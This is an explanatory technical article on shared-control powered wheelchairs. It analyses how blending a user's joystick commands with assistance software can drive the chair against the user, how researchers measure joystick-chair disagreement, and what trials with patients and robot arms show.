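# Detecting and resolving conflict when a wheelchair user steers against the chair's assistance

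## How assistance can drive a wheelchair against its user

A powered wheelchair runs on electric motors, and its user steers, usually with a joystick. Some people who need a powered wheelchair cannot drive it safely. Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, note that tips, falls and collisions account for most accidents, and that clinicians report that users have trouble steering in confined spaces. A smart wheelchair adds sensors and a computer that take on part of the driving. On some chairs the computer only limits speed near an obstacle or a drop. On others, mostly in research laboratories, it also estimates where the user wants to go and helps drive there. Engineers call this shared control or shared autonomy.

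The software's estimate of where the user wants to go is sometimes wrong. The chair then heads for one room while the user pushes the joystick towards another, and whether the user can redirect it depends on how the software combines the joystick input with its own steering commands.

### From the joystick to the motors

A joystick push has a direction and a size, so it is a vector and can be drawn as an arrow inside a circle, with the resting stick at the centre and a full push at the rim. LUCI, a commercial sensor kit that Loke and colleagues built on, represents input this way. The arrow is the user command, and its direction sets how sharply the chair turns while its length sets how fast the chair goes. People who cannot work a joystick may drive with switches in a headrest or by sipping and puffing on a straw. Commands from those devices cover fewer points in the same circle.

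The software computes a second arrow, the autonomy command, which is the motion it would choose if nobody touched the stick. The motors can follow only one command at a time. The usual way to get one from two is linear blending, a weighted average:

output command = (1 − *a*) × user command + *a* × autonomy command

Here *a* is the assistance weight, a number from 0 to 1. At *a* = 0 the user drives alone, and at *a* = 1 the joystick has no effect. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) reported that wheelchair researchers had widely adopted this formula. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers robot arms and brain-controlled devices, still described it as a common choice.

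Designs differ mainly in what sets *a*. *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, 2017) used a wheelchair simulator in which *a* rose exponentially as obstacles left less free space, until the planner had nearly all the control beside a wall. This cut the average number of collisions from 29 to about 9 for ten able-bodied participants driving with the sip-and-puff straw. *CoNav Chair* (2025) instead sets the user's share from how often the user steers, and it mixes predicted motions where the others mix momentary commands.

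For wrong destinations, the most important rule is the one that ties *a* to the software's confidence in a goal, meaning the probability it gives that goal. The software keeps a list of candidate goals, such as the doors, the desk and the bed, and assigns each a probability. Together, these probabilities are called its belief. The software updates them by Bayes' rule with every push on the joystick, so a push towards the desk raises the desk's probability and lowers the rest. Once one goal is much more probable than the others, the software steers for it and raises *a*. *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024), which concerns a remote robot steered by brain signals, uses the confidence directly as the weight. At a confidence of 0.8, the user's own command counts for a fifth of the output.

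Someone whose input is slow or shaky gains most when the chair takes over the tedious part of a trip it has correctly recognised. But the chair can assign a high probability to the wrong destination, because the probabilities must add up to one across the goals on its list. If the user's real destination is missing from the list, its share goes to the other goals.

### A corridor with two doors

A corridor has door B on the left, partway along, and door A at the far end. The user enters wanting B and pushes forward, which fits both doors. Because this user goes to A on most days, the software starts out favouring A, so the belief in A rises and *a* rises with it.

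The user cannot see this happening, because driving straight ahead is the right way to either door. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem for robot arms. An arm taking the most efficient route to a tissue may also be moving towards a cup, and a user without access to the robot's belief cannot tell whether the help matches the intention. In the corridor, the user finds out at door B, when the chair keeps going, and pulls the joystick back hard. Pushing the joystick against the chair's assisted motion like this is called counter-steering.

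If motion towards A is positive and full speed is 1, the autonomy command is +1 and the user command is −1, so the output is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1. At *a* = 0.5 the output is zero and the chair stands still. At *a* = 0.6 it is 0.2, so the chair keeps moving towards A at a fifth of full speed while its user pulls the stick fully back. At *a* = 0.8 the chair moves towards A at three fifths of full speed.

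That assumes a full pull, which many wheelchair users cannot manage. If a user can pull only a fraction *m* of the way, the two commands cancel when the assistance's weight is *a* = *m* / (1 + *m*). With a half pull, they cancel at *a* = 1/3, when the user nominally still has two thirds of the control.

| User's push against the chair | Weight at which the chair stops | Speed against the user at *a* = 0.6 |
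|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.20 of full speed |
| Three quarters | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| A quarter | 0.20 | 0.50 |

So users with the weakest push lose control of the chair first, and they are also the most likely to need a smart wheelchair. A designer can reduce this problem by rescaling the joystick so that each user's comfortable limit counts as a full push, which brings the threshold back to one half. But rescaling doesn't help a user whose strength fades during the afternoon.

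The two commands can also conflict without being directly opposed. Suppose the user sees door B coming and pushes the stick fully left, which turns most chairs on the spot. With *a* = 0.6 and the autonomy command straight ahead, the output points only about 34 degrees left of forward, at 72 per cent of full size. The chair follows a gentle curve that matches neither command and probably ends at the wall beyond the door.

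### What the user may be opposing

A user may steer against the chair even when the software has identified the right door. Suppose that, in the same corridor, the software has correctly settled on B, but a cleaning trolley stands in front of the door. The planner steers right to go round it, while the user pushes left, perhaps because that leaves a better angle through the doorway. They differ only about the path, so if the chair responded by ruling out B, it would become wrong about the destination as well. Blending can also fail here, because the average of passing on the left and passing on the right can be straight into the trolley. Ezeh and colleagues make the general point that linear blending does not guarantee safety. Their own planner aimed at a spot one metre away in whatever direction the user was pushing, rather than at a destination such as a room, so conflict in their simulator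 could be about path or clearance but never about a wrong room.

The user may also be pushing against the safeguard layer, the collision and drop-off protection that can limit motion whoever is steering. For example, somebody steps out of door B and the chair brakes, but the user has seen the person, judged the gap to be wide enough, and keeps pushing. Such a layer can also turn the chair. Loke and colleagues added a program called REACT to LUCI. When LUCI has to cut the user's speed sharply, REACT examines 21 alternative headings in a 120-degree cone around the user's push and picks one using a score that combines safety with closeness to what the user asked for. The chair may therefore turn up to 60 degrees away from the push without predicting where the user is going.

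If the chair gives way in this case, someone could be hurt. One of the four wheelchair users in that study, a man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision, had 33 safety incidents when driving unassisted, 4 with LUCI, and 7 with LUCI and REACT together. If his chair had treated every push against it as proof that it had the wrong destination and withdrawn all its help, he would have lost that protection when he needed it.

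Only the dispute over which door to go to is a wrong-goal conflict. But the software receives the same input, a hard push to the left, whether the user objects to the destination, the trolley route or the braking. A single reading of the stick can show only disagreement, which is a measured difference between two commands at one moment. Conflict means that the disagreement persists because the user's aims and the chair's cannot both be met.

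### A deadlock between a drawer and a notepad

A clear published case of a wrong-goal conflict involves a robot arm rather than a wheelchair. In *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had people use a joystick to steer a seven-jointed arm around a mock household. One program they tested was a standard design that infers the user's goal from a fixed list, here a notepad and some tape, and blends its own commands with the user's. When a user wanted one of those two items, the program worked well and took less effort than steering alone.

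Then a user tried to open a drawer, which was not on the list. The drawer and the notepad were both in front of the robot, so the first part of the motion suited either, and the program classified it as a reach for the notepad. The probability it assigned to the notepad kept rising. When the user's commands turned towards the drawer, the assistance kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck. The user kept pushing, but the program never handed back control. The same task succeeded without assistance.

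The paper presents this single illustrated episode as a representative failure and as the reason for leaving that program out of the later comparisons. It doesn't report how often the deadlock occurred. The episode does show that a missing list entry alone can cause the failure, without any fault in the sensors or motors.

The arithmetic above gives a standstill at only one exact weight, but real commands change with position, which is probably why the arm stuck. In *SARI*, the longer journal version of the work, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) analyse a simplified model in which the human's command is, on average, the remaining distance to the human's goal. If the robot's command follows the same pattern for its own goal, the blend comes to rest between the two goals for any fixed *a* strictly between 0 and 1. At *a* = 0.6, that point is 60 per cent of the way from the drawer to the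 notepad. Something similar could happen in the corridor if the planner slows down for door A while the user holds a full pull backwards. At *a* = 0.6, the chair would halt where the planned speed has fallen to two thirds of full, leaving the user stuck well past B and short of A.

Loke and colleagues cite earlier work on wheelchairs showing that blending can deadlock or behave unpredictably when the inferred intent is ambiguous or confidence is low. The drawer case is more troubling because confidence was high.

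SARI, a later method from the same laboratory, learns from the user's past sessions and lowers *a* when the current input resembles none of them. In a second study, with ten non-disabled participants, Jonnavittula and colleagues also capped *a* at 0.6 so that the human could always steer. But if the user and the robot give equal and opposite commands, a weight of 0.6 still moves the machine in the robot's direction. The user can overcome the robot's command only if it is less than two thirds the size of their own. A competing program that matched input to known tasks kept *a* close to the cap even on tasks it did not know, and users took longer with it than with no help. SARI's weight stayed significantly lower. The one disabled participant, in a separate pilot, did only tasks the robot already knew, so the pilot does not show how SARI treats a disabled user with a goal the robot does not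 know.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of goals with one that a language model keeps adding to as the scene changes. No goal's probability may exceed 0.95, and the robot arm stops assisting if the user's input points away from the motion for every listed goal. The assistance's weight is zero until the belief in some goal passes 0.8, and it never exceeds 0.1. At that weight, a user can overcome a full opposing command with anything more than a ninth of a full push. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred this system to the alternatives, one of which users said "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". People spent less time working the joystick than with unaided steering, but their tasks were not noticeably faster or more successful. It is less clear whether the system would help someone who struggles to hold a steady course,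 since assistance that a weak push can override will also do little to correct a shaky one.

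## Measuring disagreement between the joystick and the chair

Software must measure counter-steering before it can respond to it. A joystick push is a vector, so the natural measure is how much it differs from a second vector in direction and length. Choosing the second vector is harder. It can be the autonomy command, the output command sent to the motors, or the motion that wheel sensors record. Wheelchair researchers have used "disagreement" for comparisons with more than one of these, so figures that look comparable often measure different things.

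### Angle and length

Call the user command *u* and the second arrow *v*. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give a formula for the angle between them. They used it on a robot arm, but it works for a wheelchair too:

angular disagreement = atan2(|*u* × *v*|, *u* · *v*)

The dot product, *u* · *v*, is the product of the two forward parts plus the product of the two leftward parts. The cross product, *u* × *v*, is the forward part of *u* times the leftward part of *v*, minus the leftward part of *u* times the forward part of *v*. The function atan2 uses the dot product and the size of the cross product to calculate the angle between *u* and *v*, from 0 to 180 degrees. If the user pushes fully left and *v* points straight ahead, the dot product is 0, the cross product has size 1, and the angle is 90 degrees.

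The vertical bars discard the sign of the cross product, but a wheelchair designer may prefer to keep it because it can help distinguish tremor from deliberate steering. A trembling hand swings to both sides of the chair's course, so its signed angles average close to zero, whereas a user steering toward a door on the left keeps producing angles with the same sign.

This angle is measured in the joystick's circle, not on the floor. Pushing the joystick fully left turns most chairs on the spot, so commands 90 degrees apart don't produce paths at right angles. One axis of the circle is speed and the other is turning rate, so the software has to divide each by its maximum before it can compare them. If a therapist halves the chair's maximum turning rate, an autonomy command for the same curve will have a different angle.

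For the lengths, Loke and colleagues use the percentage difference between the two arrows. Their definition leaves open what the percentage is a percentage of, and the most natural reading is the user's own push:

magnitude disagreement = | |*u*| − |*v*| | / |*u*|

The alternative is to divide by a full push. If the chair cuts a gentle push of 0.2 to 0.1, dividing by the user's own push gives 50 per cent, and dividing by a full push gives 10 per cent. The first figure is more informative for a user who can only push gently, because it shows that the chair has removed half of what the user asked for.

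### Which second arrow

Suppose the user pushes fully left, the autonomy command is straight ahead, and both commands have full length. The two commands are 90 degrees apart whatever the assistance weight *a* is. With linear blending, the angle between the user's command and the output does vary with *a*, and its tangent is *a* / (1 − *a*).

| Assistance weight | Angle from autonomy command | Angle from output command | Length of output |
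|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 90° | 14° | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 90° | 76° | 0.82 |
| 1 | 90° | 90° | 1.00 |

The angle between the joystick command and the autonomy command measures how far the user's choice differs from the software's. To measure how much the chair has changed the user's choice before it reaches the motors, use the angle between the joystick command and the output. In the top row, the software may have picked the wrong door, but the user has nothing to resist because the chair follows the joystick exactly.

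Collier and her co-authors argue for comparing the user's input with the output. They draw on the comparator model, a cognitive science theory that people compare the expected result of an action with the actual result and feel less in control when the two differ. In their study, 24 people steered the arm at assistance weights from 0 to 1. Average angles were larger in trials where participants rated their sense of control below neutral. But the study can't show that the angle itself lowered the ratings, because the experimenters set the weight, and a higher weight both enlarges the angle and takes control away in every other respect. Collier and her co-authors also warn that their results may not carry over directly to disabled users.

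Measuring the joystick's angle from the output has a drawback for detecting a wrong destination, because the angle shrinks when the chair yields to the user. Suppose the chair responds to the leftward push by lowering *a* from 0.8 to 0.2. The angle from the output drops from 76 to 14 degrees, although the software still favours door A as strongly as before. If the software treats the small angle as agreement, it will raise *a* again and the conflict will restart. The angle from the autonomy command stays at 90 degrees until the planner changes course. A chair that blends the joystick and autonomy commands already computes both the autonomy command and the output, so it can log both angles with almost no extra computation.

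Some chairs have no autonomy command to compare with the user's input. REACT does not steer toward a set destination, so Loke and colleagues compare the user's input with the output after the assistance has changed it. In this comparison, limiting speed can create angular disagreement even without any steering assistance, because LUCI limits the forward and turning parts of a command separately. If a user pushes halfway between forward and left and LUCI halves only the forward part, the resulting command points 18 degrees further left. This is probably one reason LUCI alone, without REACT's steering, generally produced more angular disagreement than unassisted driving.

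Measured motion is closest to what the user feels, but it lags behind the joystick. Ingraham, Zaino and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Joystick Interactions and Movement Patterns of Toddlers With Disabilities*, fitted sensors to a small powered chair for children aged one to three. With no child aboard, the chair began to move 0.33 seconds after the stick went forward, took about a second to reach its peak speed, and needed almost a second to stop after the stick was released. Only 48 per cent of the children's joystick interactions moved the chair. The chair had no steering assistance, yet if a user snapped the stick from full forward to full back, comparing the stick with measured motion would show 180 degrees of disagreement until the chair stopped.

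An adult's chair will have different delays, and a designer can allow for them by comparing the joystick push with the motion the chair should have reached by then. Measured motion is still worth recording because it is the only one of the three that can reveal a slipping wheel or a sideways slope pulling the chair off course.

### When the commands cancel

When opposing commands cancel, as they do in the corridor when the user pulls fully back at *a* = 0.5, the output has no length or direction, so the angle is undefined. But in most programming languages atan2 of two zeros returns zero, so the software would record perfect agreement while the user pulls as hard as possible on a chair that will not move.

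The angle is also not useful close to that point. At *a* = 0.49 the output is 2 per cent of full speed backwards, the direction the user is pulling, so the angle is 0 degrees. At *a* = 0.51 the output is 2 per cent forwards and the angle is 180 degrees. If *a* is exactly 0.5 but the pull is 5 degrees off straight, the output points almost sideways and the angle is about 88 degrees. The user could hardly tell these cases apart, since the chair is nearly still in all of them. Magnitude disagreement barely changes across the three cases, at 98, 98 and 96 per cent.

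Comparing magnitudes can also miss a conflict. At *a* = 1, the chair drives towards door A at full speed while the user pulls fully back. The two arrows are equally long, so magnitude disagreement is zero, and only the angle between them shows the conflict.

A single measure can cover both cases. Subtract the output from the user command and take the length of what remains. Under linear blending this works out as

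|*u* − output| = *a* × |*u* − autonomy|

In the nearly cancelling cases the gap is 0.98, 1.02 and 1.00, so it doesn't jump as the angle does. But it doesn't distinguish slowing from turning, since halving the speed of a full push gives a gap of 0.5, and so does turning it by 29 degrees at unchanged speed. A chair that has to distinguish braking from steering needs the angle and the lengths separately. The simplest safeguard is to compute the angle only when both arrows exceed some minimum length, and to count a strong push with almost no output as disagreement.

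Collier and colleagues didn't have this problem because their program blended only the directions and took the arm's speed from the joystick, except very close to the goal. The output therefore had the same magnitude as the user's input, and the angle captured nearly all the disagreement. A designer who uses their measure for a chair with ordinary linear blending has to add magnitude to it.

### Percentages of what?

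Much of the direct wheelchair evidence comes from a group at the University of Málaga, which tested its chair with patients at a rehabilitation hospital in Rome. In *An Adaptive Scheme for Wheelchair Navigation Collaborative Control* (2008), Urdiales, Peula and colleagues defined disagreement as the difference in angle between "the human output and the robot output". They repeated the definition in *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation* (2011).

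The 2011 results suggest that "robot output" here means what the chair does after blending, although the phrase seems at first to mean the autonomy command. Urdiales and colleagues explain one patient's high reading by saying that the chair's combined behaviour did not match the user's commands. In a later paper from the same group, *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*, Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval state that disagreement is the angle between the combined command and the user's. Loke and colleagues also compare the user's command with the output, so the two research groups probably measured much the same thing, despite the difference in wording.

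The studies may not have used the same scale. Loke and colleagues give one result as both 3.34 per cent and 6.02 degrees, so 100 per cent on their scale is 180 degrees. The Málaga papers give no conversion. The 2008 paper reports an average disagreement of 24.58 and the 2011 paper an overall average of 25.13, both without a unit, although the 2011 paper's tables for a single patient are in per cent.

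If 100 per cent means 180 degrees here too, the 2011 average is 45 degrees. If it means 90 degrees, the average is 23 degrees, and if the figure was already in degrees, it is 25. One patient averaged 54.93, which would be 99 degrees on the 180-degree scale. The chair would then have moved slightly against that patient's push on average, yet the patient completed the runs. A smaller scale therefore seems more plausible, but this is a guess.

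Fdez-Carmona and colleagues define disagreement as an angle and report it in per cent, but they interpret one patient's 21.5 per cent as fighting the assistance "more than a 20% of the time". This confuses the size of an angle with a share of time. On a 180-degree scale, someone who pushes 39 degrees away from the chair's course throughout a trip would score 21.5 per cent, and so would someone who opposes it completely for about a fifth of the trip. The second person looks much more like a user whose chair has the wrong destination.

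Differences in magnitude would also need careful interpretation on the Málaga chair. Its software multiplies the user's and the chair's commands by efficiency scores from 0 to 1, based on how smooth, direct and safe each command is, and then adds half of each result. When the two commands are identical and both score 0.8, the output is only 0.8 times as long as either command, which would count as 20 per cent magnitude disagreement even though the commands match.

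### Disagreement without any assistance

Urdiales and colleagues found that disagreement between the joystick and the chair never fell below about 7 per cent, even when patients drove alone, and they attributed this to how the wheelchair handled. A safeguard layer still stepped in to prevent collisions, though, so some of the 7 per cent may come from that. Seven per cent would be about 13 degrees on a 180-degree scale and about 6 degrees on a 90-degree scale.

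Loke and colleagues measured the baseline disagreement in their own chair by comparing the user's input with the executed command, with no assistance running. They found an angular disagreement of 6.02 degrees (standard deviation 4.08) and a magnitude disagreement of 11.2 per cent (standard deviation 6.3). They attribute such baseline disagreement to the hardware and software, and cite 8 to 10 per cent as typical, from a 2013 paper by the Málaga group.

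Timing is a likely cause. If the executed command is recorded 70 milliseconds behind the joystick, and the user is sweeping the stick around at 90 degrees a second, the two arrows differ by about 6 degrees. Motor controllers also usually smooth out sudden changes, so the executed command's arrow is shorter than the joystick's when the user speeds up abruptly. Because the angle has no sign, errors to the left and right add up instead of cancelling.

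A chair can't reliably detect disagreement below the noise floor. Two standard deviations above the 2026 averages are about 14 degrees and 24 per cent. In the perpendicular case, the angle between the joystick and the output reaches 14 degrees only when *a* is about 0.2. On a wheelchair with Fu and colleagues' cap of 0.1, a push at right angles to the autonomy command would differ from the output by about 6 degrees, which is too little to distinguish from noise, though it would still differ from the autonomy command by 90 degrees.

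Designers can use these figures as a starting point for other chairs, but not as limits. The figures come from four drivers, and the standard deviation of an average is a poor guide to how far a single reading can stray. The baseline also uses a slightly different second arrow from the assisted trials, in which Loke and colleagues took the output before the chair executed it, so subtracting the baseline from the assisted figures could remove too much. In later work from the Málaga group, Fdez-Carmona and colleagues reported averages below 3 per cent for all nine of their patients when the assistance adapted to each one's skill. Either the scale had changed or the group's earlier floor of 7 per cent was not a true minimum.

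People have a similar threshold. Most participants in the arm study did not notice a change of 0.1 in the assistance weight, while more than half correctly identified a change of 0.2. So a chair may detect disagreements too small for its user to feel.

### What the joystick shows on its own

Other measures use only the joystick input, and they help to explain a high disagreement reading. Urdiales and colleagues define intervention level as the share of time in which the user moves the joystick. They wanted it to be high, because their chair relies on the user for commands and they feared that people who stopped steering would lose the skills they still had. *CoNav Chair* uses a similar figure, based on the rate of joystick inputs, but treats a high value as a burden, because its chair can drive to a chosen destination by itself and every push is extra work for the user. On such a chair, a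 sudden rise in intervention may be an early sign that the user objects, while on Urdiales's chair it may only mean that the user is driving.

Intervention level also affects how to average disagreement, because disagreement is undefined while the stick is at rest. Suppose a user pushes at right angles to the chair's course for half a trip and leaves the stick at rest for the other half. The average disagreement is 90 degrees if the software skips the rest periods and 45 degrees if it counts them as zero disagreement.

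Joystick variation records changes of more than 10 per cent in the stick's position. The Málaga group used it as an indirect measure of workload, but noted that spasms can also cause it. The result may depend on how often the software reads the stick. If a user moves the stick from the centre to the rim in half a second, it travels 20 per cent between readings at ten readings a second, so each change exceeds the threshold. At a hundred readings a second, it travels only 2 per cent between readings, and comparing neighbouring readings would miss the movement.

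Inconsistency is how much a user's input varies between similar situations. It helps to separate steady opposition from erratic steering, since a user who pushes left every time at the same doorway will have high disagreement but low inconsistency. The 2008 paper called this quantity "consistency" and expected it to be high in people with good cognitive abilities, although by its definition a higher number means more variation. Its average of 12.2 is best compared with the 13.37 that the 2011 paper reports as inconsistency. Because the measure requires several similar situations, it is better suited to describing a driver's overall behavior than their steering at a given moment.

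An input bout is one continuous use of the joystick, from when the stick leaves neutral until it returns. Ingraham and colleagues end a bout only after the stick has stayed at neutral for 100 milliseconds, so that a brief pass through the centre doesn't split one action into two. Loke and colleagues treat the number of bouts as a sign of how many separate corrections a driver makes, and the length of the bouts as a sign of sustained control. Ingraham and colleagues also record the range of angles the stick covers within a bout. A long bout within a narrow range means the user is holding one direction, as a person trying to reach door B would.

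These measures work less well with other input devices. The sip-and-puff straw in Loke and colleagues' study gave only four commands. If those are forward, back, left and right, a user who wants to go 40 degrees left of forward has to choose between forward and left. If the user chooses forward, the measured disagreement is 40 degrees even when the autonomy command points exactly where the user wants to go. Some straw users also latch forward motion on and then only steer, so they can go long stretches without giving any input while the chair does what they want.

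Counts also take time to build up. *Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks*, a small pilot study, compared novices and experts by the number and direction of their joystick movements. It found no significant difference on simple tasks such as 90-degree turns, possibly because the tasks were so short. A conflict over a doorway may also last only a few seconds and contain one or two bouts, so the direction and length of the current bout will usually be more useful than the count.

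## What it means when wheelchair users fight the assistance

A user who steers against the chair may object to its destination, path or braking, or may not know how to get through a doorway. Some drivers feel comfortable with the help even when measured disagreement is high. The best direct evidence comes from hospital in-patients in Rome in 2007 and from four experienced wheelchair users whose results were published in 2026. Nobody in either set of trials deliberately gave the chair a wrong destination, so the trials show other causes of counter-steering. A chair has to rule out those causes before treating counter-steering as a sign that its destination is wrong.

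### The Rome trials

The Málaga group ran its trials in July 2007 at the Fondazione Santa Lucia, a rehabilitation hospital. Doctors chose volunteers with a wide range of abilities. The volunteers averaged 23.47, with a deviation of 8.57, on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of cognition on which 24 is the usual threshold for dementia. They averaged 64.2, with a deviation of nearly 30, on the Barthel index, which scores independence in daily activities out of 100.

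In the 2011 paper by Urdiales and colleagues, the main task was to drive from a corridor through a door about 90 centimetres wide into a room, and back out. Each volunteer crossed the doorway with assistance at least twice in each direction and drove both ways along the corridor with and without assistance, for at least eight runs in total. Everyone finished with assistance. Doctors ruled out unassisted door crossings because many of the patients would probably have failed, so the hardest task has no unassisted baseline.

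The 2008 paper reports 36 in-patients and the 2011 paper 30, but these are probably not separate groups of patients. Both papers give the same hospital and month, and their averages and deviations for cognition, depression and independence match to two decimal places. The mean disagreements of 24.58 and 25.13 per cent are therefore probably not independent evidence. The scale is also uncertain, and the deviations of 23.3 and 19.94 are nearly as large as the means.

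The chair may have caused some of this disagreement. On its own, the planner scored 91.9 per cent for efficiency in the corridor but only 58.8 per cent at the door, where it tended to swing from side to side. One volunteer steered through the doorway straighter than the planner did. Urdiales and colleagues had avoided a stronger planner because their method gives more weight to the more efficient driver, so a very efficient planner would have taken over. No one told the patients where to begin their turn, so they could differ from the planner about that while both were heading for the same door.

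### Four patients, three explanations

In-patients 4 and 5 had average disagreements of 48.55 and 54.93, about twice the group's figure. Their inconsistency was only 4.1 and 4.15, against a group average of 13.37, so they steered in much the same way each time. Both scored close to 28 on the MMSE. Urdiales and colleagues concluded that both had severe physical disabilities and kept making the same steering errors, and that the patients noticed the chair's corrections and fought them despite needing the help. Fighting the corrections made their driving less direct. Both scored about 45 per cent for directness, which measures how well a driver holds a direction, compared with 57 per cent for the group.

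That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Without unassisted door crossings, nobody can show that either patient would have driven worse alone. In-patient 5 also had a Barthel score of 69, which counts as slight dependency on the paper's scale, although the index doesn't measure joystick control.

In-patient 5 improved a great deal with practice. An early run into the room took 195.9 seconds and covered 24.66 metres, while a later one took 53.8 seconds and covered 11.01 metres. Disagreement also fell, so at least part of the opposition seems to have come from inexperience with the chair. Software that treated that opposition as proof of a wrong goal would have abandoned the correct door while the patient was learning to drive through it.

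In-patient 28 had an MMSE score of 20 and a Barthel score of 41. This patient's disagreement was 19.46 on the way out of the room and 36.36 on the way in, where the driver has to decide when to start turning. Most of the disagreement occurred around the door. Urdiales and colleagues inferred that the patient did not know how to make the turn and that the chair was compensating. They pointed to the patient's inconsistency, which rose from 8.71 to 13.06 on the way in. But 13.06 is about average for the group, so it is weak evidence of unusual uncertainty. Their inference is better supported by the many other volunteers who stopped at the same turning point to work out a way in. A driver who is stuck there needs more help, and a chair that responded to the disagreement by handing back control would make things worse.

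A user can steer erratically without opposing the chair's assistance. At the doors, in-patient 3's inconsistency was above average, at 16.4, but disagreement was below average, at 17.3. The patient made different choices in similar situations and mostly went along with what the chair did.

Designers should not treat a disagreement of 25 as the limit that separates normal driving from conflict. In the 2011 paper, Urdiales and colleagues write that disagreement is "never over 25" because the chair always takes the user's commands into account. However, their own group average is slightly above 25, and in-patients 4, 5 and 28 were well above it. The remark may apply to some subset of the runs.

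### Cognition and the urge to fight

The Rome papers give conflicting evidence on whether a clinical test can predict who will fight the chair and why. In 2008, Urdiales and colleagues wrote that MMSE scores were "inversely proportional" to disagreement, and explained this by saying that people with less cognitive capacity agree more with the chair. The explanation contradicts the statistic, since an inverse relationship would mean that low scorers disagreed more. But the explanation does fit another remark in the same paper, that capable users tend to fight the chair when they realise they are not fully in control.

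In 2011 the group linked poor cognition to high disagreement combined with inconsistent input, and described such patients as moving the joystick at random. Neither paper gives a correlation coefficient. Both observations could be true if disagreement is high at both ends of the cognitive range, because capable drivers object to corrections and confused drivers push in no particular direction. In-patients 4 and 5 would fit at the upper end. But the group did not test this, and a cognitive score on file is a poor basis for deciding what a particular push means.

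### High disagreement and high comfort

Loke and colleagues studied four people who drove powered wheelchairs every day. They drove in a working hospital, among other patients' therapy sessions, with no assistance, with LUCI, and with LUCI and REACT together. Both kinds of assistance generally raised disagreement above the chair's noise floor for all four. Three participants completed three driving sessions and rated their comfort after each, from 1 (not comfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). The fourth completed only one because the study chair could not meet his seating needs.

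| Driver | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI with REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: motor neurone disease (ALS), joystick | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| P2: spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff | 6, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| P3: cerebral palsy and impaired vision, joystick | 3, 2, 2 | 5, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 7 |

P1 was slightly less comfortable with assistance at first, but not after the first session. P3 became far more comfortable with it. P2 and P3 also gave fewer separate control inputs on most types of task, which suggests that they needed fewer corrections even though the chair was changing their commands. P3 and P4 chose to try a van ramp that their caregivers normally handle, and both said they were confident doing so only with assistance.

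These drivers often disagreed with the chair even when they wanted its help. P3's other answers were mixed, though. He rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but his rating for how often he would do the tasks in his own setting fell from 41.3 to 34.7 per cent, and he preferred a milder setting that redirected the chair less. Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected changes of heading disoriented him because of his impaired vision. A comfort rating covers a whole session, so it can't show whether he welcomed any particular turn.

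The contrast with Rome may also be partly due to how the chairs assisted. LUCI and REACT intervene near obstacles and drop-offs, where the driver can often see the reason, while the Rome chair constantly blended its own steering into the motion. Neither LUCI nor REACT estimates a destination, so P3 could object to being turned aside but not to being taken somewhere else.

### Reading disagreement together with consistency

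A designer can learn more from disagreement by considering it together with inconsistency. The table below sorts the likely causes. Some come from the cases above, and the placement of the rest, including a wrong destination, is an inference.

| | Consistent input | Inconsistent input |
|---|---|---|
| **High disagreement** | Repeated steering error that the chair corrects (in-patients 4 and 5); a settled preference for another path; a planner that drives badly at this spot; a wrong destination | Uncertainty about how to make the manoeuvre (possibly in-patient 28); random joystick movement; spasms; a new user testing the chair |
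| **Low disagreement** | User and chair want the same thing; the user has learnt to work with the assistance; the user has given in | The user varies the route but accepts the chair's corrections (in-patient 3) |

The top-left cell, high disagreement with consistent input, is ambiguous. A user whose chair is heading for the wrong room would probably push firmly and steadily in one direction, but the two Rome patients did the same while fighting corrections on the way to the right room. This pattern therefore makes confusion and spasm less likely, but it can't establish that the chair has the wrong goal. The chair would need further evidence, such as whether the user's pushes point towards another destination on its list or only towards the other side of the doorway.

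Inconsistency can also mislead when the user's plans change. The user in the corridor usually goes to door A but today wants door B. A program that compares the push to the left at B with earlier trips will record it as inconsistent and might dismiss it as an error. It could avoid this by comparing the push only with trips to the same destination, but the chair has the destination wrong. The steadiness of the current push is a better guide at that moment.

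The table has no numerical boundaries because the Rome data aren't enough to set them. The averages of about 25 and 13 come from one group using one chair, and in-patient 28 would fall in different cells depending on which run the designer looked at.

### Disagreement that never reaches the joystick

Some users object to the assistance without steering against it, a case the discussion so far has left out. A chair that monitors only the joystick will record their objections as agreement or not record them.

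*Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of ten residents of Canadian care homes, aged 62 to 98. A researcher standing nearby simulated the software by steering the chair with a second joystick. In one mode the chair only slowed and stopped near obstacles, in another it steered away from them, and in the third it drove the whole task itself. Residents could stop the automatic mode by pulling back on the joystick or by telling a researcher. When the chair drove itself under a table, some of them shouted "stop!", waved their hands or reached out to tap the table. A joystick log would not record these clear objections.

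One resident objected to the chair's spoken directions, saying "but I do not want to go back that way", and later explained that he sometimes liked to go his own way. Another wanted the chair to go where she chose even if that was "the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. A third wanted to be able to change his mind about the destination in automatic mode. These remarks come closer to a wrong-goal conflict than anything in the Rome results, but the researchers did not test such a conflict because they assumed that the chair knew the destination in every task.

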